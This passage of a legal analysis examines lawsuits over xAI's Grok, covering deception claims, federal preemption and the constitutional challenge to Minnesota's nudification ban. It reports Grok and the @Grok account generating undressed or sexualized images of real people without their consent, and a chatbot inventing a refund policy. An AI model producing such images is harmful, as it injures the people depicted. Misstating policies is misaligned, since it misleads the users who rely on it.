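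Even that announcement covered only Grok on X, so Virginia has to argue that a literally true statement misled people by leaving out Grok's use outside X, an argument deception law allows. A parent who read in January that X had fixed the problem could easily have thought that Grok no longer undressed people anywhere. But the attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images.

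Some of Baltimore's evidence is weaker than it looks. The most damaging statement in its complaint comes from a web page, which says that "Spicy" mode "does not support uploading photos of real people." The page is not on either of xAI's usual domains, so the city will have to prove that the company was behind it. The complaint also treats a January post about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies, but the post was a reply to users from the @Grok account.

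That post may still matter here because deception cases depend on what consumers heard. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its website's chatbot had invented. A US court could reason the same way about Grok's assurance that improvements were under way, though the Canadian decision would not bind it.

Baltimore's unfairness claim cites a 1980 FTC policy statement that looks partly to "established public policy." Maryland law requires courts to give weight to how federal authorities interpret the Federal Trade Commission Act, but Congress amended that act in 1994 so that public policy can't be the main basis for finding a practice unfair. The city therefore needs to prove substantial injury that people could not avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh. It has plenty of evidence of injury, but weighing that injury against the benefits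 would involve the same dispute over safer designs as the private product liability suits.

The term "unconscionable" in Oregon's statute has historically been used for dealings between a seller and a customer. The statute's examples include taking advantage of a customer's ignorance and letting a customer enter a transaction that brings no real benefit. The list is not exclusive, but the people Grok's images harmed most were often not its customers, and the customers who requested the images got what they wanted.

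The penalties could vary by a factor of hundreds of thousands depending on what counts as one violation. If a Virginia court counted each misleading statement once, four statements would cost the companies $10,000. If it counted each consumer who received them, the penalty for a million accounts would be $2.5 billion. Virginia's attorney general speaks of "millions of Virginians" on X, and Baltimore estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents have accounts (the figures it cites work out to about 173,000). Some account holders may not have read a rule or seen a Grok image.

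Virginia must also prove willfulness. Its statute lets the state make an initial case by showing that a company continued a practice after the attorney general formally notified it of the violation. The January 23 letter does not fully match that kind of notice, because its complaints were more about the pictures than about what the companies had told consumers.

Winning on the deception claims would do little for the people in the pictures. Penalties go to the government, and restitution normally repays consumers for money they spent. The companies could also comply with a narrow order by changing only their statements. If X dropped its "zero tolerance" language and warned users that Grok might generate undressed images of them, it would remove much of the basis for the deception claim without removing the pictures. That is presumably why all three plaintiffs included claims about how Grok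 works. Those claims raise the questions that the deception theory avoids, because the court must consider whether Section 230 or the First Amendment bars it from ordering a company to change what its model generates.

### Whether federal action would displace these laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When the idea returned that autumn, Oregon's attorney general joined the opposition with a letter of November 25, which is listed in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Letters*. Congress does not seem to have passed a general preemption law as of December 6, 2026.

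President Trump has tried to achieve some of this without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the department has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The department has supported part of xAI's case against Minnesota, which shows it is willing to intervene over nudification. The order also called for proposed legislation that would not preempt state laws on child safety.

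The White House's March 2026 recommendations would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, including CSAM laws applied to AI-generated images. They would also stop states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models.

If Congress adopted those recommendations, laws like Virginia's deepfake statute would survive because they punish people for what they do with an image. AB 1831 and SB 1381 would also survive, at least as applied to users. Tennessee's law and the CSAM provisions of the Texas act would probably survive as child safety measures.

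AB 621 would be most at risk because it specifically covers digital images, protects adults as well as children, and makes companies liable for helping others violate it. Its claim against whoever "created" an image might survive, but only if a court found that xAI created the image rather than just supplying a tool that a user misused.

The consumer protection suits ought to be the safest against a company, because their statutes apply to businesses generally and the alleged wrong is the companies' own statements. xAI could still argue that the states are using a general law to punish it for its users' crimes. That argument would be weak against a claim that X lied about a safeguard, but stronger against a claim that Grok's design was unfair or unconscionable. Much would depend on how Congress defined "third party's unlawful conduct" and whether the law covered cases that states had already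 filed.

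## Minnesota's nudification ban and the First Amendment

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools lacks two requirements that make most other laws hard to use against xAI. The state does not have to prove what anyone at the company knew, and the picture does not have to show nudity. xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because it lacks these requirements.

### What House File 1606 prohibits

Governor Tim Walz signed House File 1606 on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. According to the Minnesota House's *New law bans access to nudification technology*, a person who "owns or controls" a website, app or other service may neither let users nudify pictures with it nor nudify pictures "on behalf of a user." The law also forbids advertising such a service. The phrase "on behalf of a user" closely describes what the @Grok account did in public threads.

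A picture is nudified if software alters or generates it to depict an "intimate part" that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. It must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person. The statute takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast "of a human being." The legislature wrote that list for sexual assault cases, where it matters which part of the body somebody touched. The list is much broader when applied to pictures, because swimwear exposes the inner thighs and "breast" is not limited to women.

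The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and a person shown in a nudified picture can sue the company for damages. In the complaint, xAI describes the law as one of strict liability, under which a company can be liable whenever a user manages to create such a picture, even if the company didn't know about it or intend it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law exempts software that requires a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Act Summary*). This exception covers a conventional photo editor but not a tool like Grok, which needs only a short written request.

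If a user uploads a photo of a woman in jeans and a sweater and Grok makes a realistic picture of her in a bikini, xAI has broken Minnesota's ban because the picture shows her inner thighs and part of her breasts. The same picture would normally fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Minnesota Attorney General also reads the ban this way, and told the court that it covers a picture in which software has put a fully clothed person into a Speedo, but not a photo of a swimmer who chose to wear one.

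Edits of photos that already show some skin are harder to classify. "Depict" presumably means showing the body part uncovered, because otherwise most photos of clothed people would already depict one. On that reading, replacing a swimsuit with a nude body clearly violates the law, but replacing it with a smaller swimsuit may not, since the original already showed some of the same areas.

### xAI's objections and the state's evidence of harm

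xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison in Minnesota's federal court on July 27, 2026. It does not contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of AI-made nudes of real people without their consent, according to Fortune (2026). It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much. In particular, it objects that the law:

- covers pictures without any nudity, such as shirtless men and people in swimwear;
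- has no exception for political, artistic, journalistic, medical or other valuable images;
- applies even if the person in the picture consented;
- applies even if nobody shares the picture;
- gives no protection to a company that forbids nudification and enforces its rules.

According to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*, xAI's lawyers said at the August hearing that the legislature should have used the definitions in Minnesota's existing deepfake law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

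Minnesota bases its case on the harm nudification does. Three women told a House committee in February 2026 that a man they had trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Megan Hurley, said she missed two months of work, spent her savings and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify the other women. The state also cites lawsuits against xAI, including two that Arkansas families filed in July 2026 over images Grok allegedly generated of their daughters under 15.

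Some of the state's figures are less convincing. Minnesota told the court that NCMEC had received more than 440,000 reports of child pornography created with generative AI in the first half of 2025. But NCMEC counted only a little over 7,000 reports for the whole year that involved users generating or possessing such material. This does little damage to the state's case, because xAI accepts that the harm is real. The dispute is over how much speech Minnesota may restrict to prevent it.

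### Whether the law regulates speech or a tool

Minnesota's first defense is that its law bans a software feature, not a kind of speech. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (July 2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that a company does not gain speech rights by making a tool that other people use to express themselves.

In its later brief, the state relies partly on cases about software for copying DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted films. The judges accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that the government could restrict this program because of what it did.

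The comparison to *Corley* is weaker than the state suggests. The order in that case applied regardless of what the disc contained, whereas Minnesota's law applies only if the finished picture shows certain parts of a real person's body. The law therefore lets Grok replace a winter coat with an evening dress but not with a swimsuit, although the software does essentially the same thing in both cases.

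The Supreme Court has also refused to treat creating speech differently from publishing it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's restrictions on violent video games, the Court wrote that whether a law applies to "creating, distributing, or consuming speech makes no difference." xAI relies on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state responds that the newspaper was itself a speaker, while xAI only supplies the equipment. That distinction may defeat a claim that xAI is speaking, but it does not show that the law leaves users' speech unrestricted.

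### Whose speech a Grok image is

In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar then about to join the University of Minnesota's law faculty, said the speech rights in the suit could belong to the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the picture, since the First Amendment also protects receiving information. He guessed that courts would eventually consider all three, but expected clear guidance to take years.

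xAI's own claim to the speech is uncertain. Its staff decide how to train Grok and what it should refuse, but nobody there chooses what a particular picture will express. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social networks' decisions about which posts to display as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company left such decisions to an AI tool. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida chatbot case, the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

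But the same judge let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights, as xAI wants to do in Minnesota. The state says xAI cannot speak for its users because their interests conflict. xAI forbids them to nudify real people and has sued at least one user, Terry Wayne Harwood, for allegedly doing so. The state also made this argument in a motion to dismiss the case, which MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026) summarizes.

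This argument works for users who want to undress a stranger in an image, but xAI's case depends on users who want a joke picture of a shirtless governor or a picture of themselves in a swimsuit. xAI has no obvious conflict with those users. It also has a good reason to argue the case properly, because it would have to pay the penalties itself. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court let booksellers challenge a law partly on their customers' behalf, and xAI will probably be able to do the same for its users.

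Calling Grok's images protected speech does not necessarily contradict xAI's position that users make them. A printer can defend customers' right to publish pamphlets without claiming to have written any. The two positions would conflict only if xAI claimed the images as its own expression, and so far it has described them as users' creations. That description leaves xAI little basis for claiming speech rights of its own, which is why Minnesota challenges its right to represent users.

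xAI also does not seem to have pleaded Section 230. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists the First Amendment as the only legal basis for the complaint. X Corp. did invoke Section 230 when it sued over Minnesota's election deepfake law in 2025. xAI may have left it out for tactical reasons, since a ruling that Grok's images are partly the company's own creation would help everyone suing it for damages. It could still raise Section 230 as a defense if Ellison sought penalties.

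### Which level of scrutiny applies

If the law restricts speech, the court must decide how strong a justification Minnesota needs. A law that singles out speech for its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but not to be the least restrictive option.

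Minnesota argues that its ban should receive intermediate scrutiny because the ban applies regardless of the message a nudified picture conveys. The state compares the ban to local rules on nude dancing, which the Supreme Court has allowed to reduce crime and other side effects around clubs. But the harm of nudification comes directly from what the picture shows about a real person, and an official has to examine the picture's subject matter to decide whether the law applies. Both points suggest that the law is content-based.

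Minnesota has some support in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. But adults in Texas could still see the material after proving their age. Minnesota bars services from making nudified images at all, so its law restricts speech more directly. Strict scrutiny therefore seems more likely, unless the court accepts that the ban regulates only a tool and not speech.

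Strict scrutiny would not automatically defeat the law. In *Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Minnesota, applied that standard and upheld a conviction involving a pornographic morphed image of a real child. The Minnesota Supreme Court also applied strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020) and upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent.

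The new law also lacks limits that the court in *Casillas* relied on to find the older statute narrow enough. The older statute applied only if a person intentionally shared a sexual image without consent in circumstances where the subject reasonably expected privacy, and it had a list of exceptions. Minnesota now cites *Casillas* to argue that the Constitution does not protect such images, but the court did not place them outside the First Amendment. It upheld the statute because the statute passed strict scrutiny.

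### Whether the ban is too broad

**Swimwear.** In its answer about the Speedo, the state makes a strong argument that people should be able to decide how much of their body to show the world, and that a realistic fake takes away that choice whether it shows them nude or in a bikini. Many of the women whom Grok put in bikinis in January 2026 would surely agree. But no court appears to have held that preventing unwanted swimwear pictures is a compelling interest, and xAI's concession about the state's interest concerned nudes.

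**Consent.** The same reasoning doesn't explain why the law covers images of people who consented. A shop's app that shows a customer how she would look in a swimsuit could violate it, and so could Grok's picture of Elon Musk in a bikini if the original photo showed him dressed. Minnesota replies that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. That may be enough under intermediate scrutiny, where courts consider whether there are other ways to communicate, but it doesn't help the customer who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her before she buys it. Kosseff thinks the lack of a consent exception is probably xAI's most important argument, because it distinguishes this law from most other intimate-image laws.

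**Satire.** According to Gizmodo, xAI showed the court an AI-made image of Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, and said the image could violate the law. Minnesota says parody is exempt because nobody would mistake it for fact. The statute's test, however, is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person. A viewer could know that the two politicians never wrestled and still believe the image shows Pritzker's actual chest.

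The state's brief is also inconsistent about satire. In it, the state says the law "fully exempts parody and satire," but also that a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman is acceptable if the creator does not use an automatic tool. The choice of tool would not matter if satire were fully exempt.

Minnesota has a better case on pictures that are never shared. Laws against sharing images do nothing about one that a stranger keeps, and removal rules work only after someone has found the picture. Lawmakers heard that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The state also argues that Grok has already shared a nudified picture when it delivers it to the user. Acting before the picture exists is more effective than removing copies afterward, and xAI's alternatives, which punish distribution, would not achieve the same thing.

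But strict scrutiny would also require the court to compare the law with narrower bans on generation. The legislature could have banned making these pictures but exempted consensual ones and obvious satire. Those exceptions would probably leave few victims unprotected, although a company would need a reliable way to check consent.

Under the statute, a company that blocks all but one of a million forbidden edits is still liable for that one. Kosseff thinks the size of the potential penalties could discourage companies from offering the technology at all. The Supreme Court had a similar concern about booksellers in *Smith v. California*. *Smith* was a criminal case, but the Court later required proof of fault in many civil libel cases for similar reasons.

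Minnesota answers that xAI can hardly claim ignorance after making more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026. This supports finding xAI at fault but does not justify punishing companies without fault. The state also cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court recognized that suing a tool's distributor may be the only practical way to stop mass copyright infringement. But the distributors in *Grokster* were liable because they had actively encouraged infringement.

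There is still a sensible case for strict liability. It is so hard to prove what a company knew about one automatically generated picture that requiring knowledge could make the ban nearly useless. The company also controls the model and can decide whether to offer edits of real people at all. A compromise would be to allow a defense for companies that prove they took reasonable precautions, so that they aren't punished for every failure.

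### The *Moody* standard

xAI is attacking the statute on its face, which means that it wants the court to declare the whole law unenforceable before the state has applied it to anyone. *Moody* makes that difficult. The Court held that judges must consider the full range of situations a law covers and compare its unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones. Such a challenge can succeed only if the unconstitutional ones are substantial in comparison.

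Minnesota says xAI has not tried to make this comparison. The complaint describes harmless uses of Grok, such as kindergarten coloring pages and candle advertisements, but the law does not apply to those. Its examples of satirical pictures of politicians are relevant, but a few examples do not show how common such pictures are.

The state's side of the comparison is less secure than the state claims. It cites CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualized images, but that total includes images of people in swimwear and underwear. If users elsewhere made similar requests, most of the images that violate the Minnesota law would be nonconsensual edits showing adults in minimal clothing but not nude. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a state may ban such edits. If it may, the law's valid applications would vastly outnumber the satire and the consensual edits, and xAI's challenge would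 probably fail. Otherwise, the invalid applications could be the majority.

xAI could try to avoid the comparison by arguing that the lack of a knowledge requirement makes every application unconstitutional, including those involving explicit nudes. The court would then have to decide whether the Constitution requires proof of fault before a state can impose a civil penalty for an unprotected image.

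A court could also save part of the law. Minnesota has asked the federal judge to let the Minnesota Supreme Court interpret "intimate part" if its meaning is unclear, and that court might read the term to exclude men's chests. Any court would find it much harder to read a consent exception into a statute that contains none. Alternatively, a judge could bar the state from enforcing the law against particular kinds of images and leave the rest in force.

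### The rulings so far

As of December 6, 2026, no court had ruled on whether the law is constitutional. All the rulings had been about whether Minnesota could enforce it while the case continued.

xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31. Frank (2026), in *Order*, wrote that waiting nearly three months after the governor's signature "suggests that harm is not immediate." He had asked the parties to agree on a temporary arrangement, but they could not, so he scheduled a hearing for August 19. Minnesota filed its motion to dismiss that day, and the judge later put it on hold at both sides' request.

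On September 4, Frank also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement against xAI until the case ended. He again relied on the delay and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, which a later judgment could not repair. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day.

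The Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction on October 2, pausing enforcement during the appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI had disputed the finding of delay and said that Grok had "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026).

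The order is somewhat surprising, because earlier in 2026 the same court held in *Maixner v. Eidsness* that even someone with a good free-speech claim must separately prove irreparable harm. Judges normally also weigh the chance of success before granting such a pause, so the panel may have thought xAI's constitutional argument was strong, or it may just have disagreed with Frank about the harm. The panel gave no reasons, so the order is weak evidence of how the appeal will end.

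The pause may also protect only xAI, which had asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. Ellison is the only defendant, and an injunction against an attorney general does not normally prevent private people from suing. A woman whose photo Grok digitally undressed after August 1 might therefore still be able to sue under the law, though xAI would surely raise the same constitutional objections.

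As of December 6, 2026, the press does not seem to have reported any later ruling in the appeal, or any penalty or private suit under the law.

### How Grok changed in Minnesota

xAI changed Grok for users in Minnesota before Frank's September ruling. It says that it disabled the capability to nudify images there and added restrictions specific to the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. It also reported an increase of more than 10 percent in the moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users.

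Minnesota told the court that if xAI can switch off the feature selectively, the law is a narrow restriction and obeying it does the company little harm. It is unclear what was left to disable, since xAI's rules already banned nudifying real people everywhere and the company says it has strong protections against this.

xAI could argue that the additional moderation shows the law is suppressing lawful edits. The strength of that argument would depend on which prompts Grok began to refuse. If most were requests to put strangers in bikinis, the law was doing what the legislature intended, but refusals of many requests from people editing pictures of themselves would support the claim that the law is too broad. xAI does not appear to have published a breakdown of the refused prompts.

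Restrictions based on the user's location also protect Minnesotans only from users in Minnesota. A user in Wisconsin could still upload a photo of a woman in Minneapolis and get whatever Grok allows in Wisconsin. The press does not seem to have reported whether xAI kept the Minnesota restrictions after the Eighth Circuit's order.
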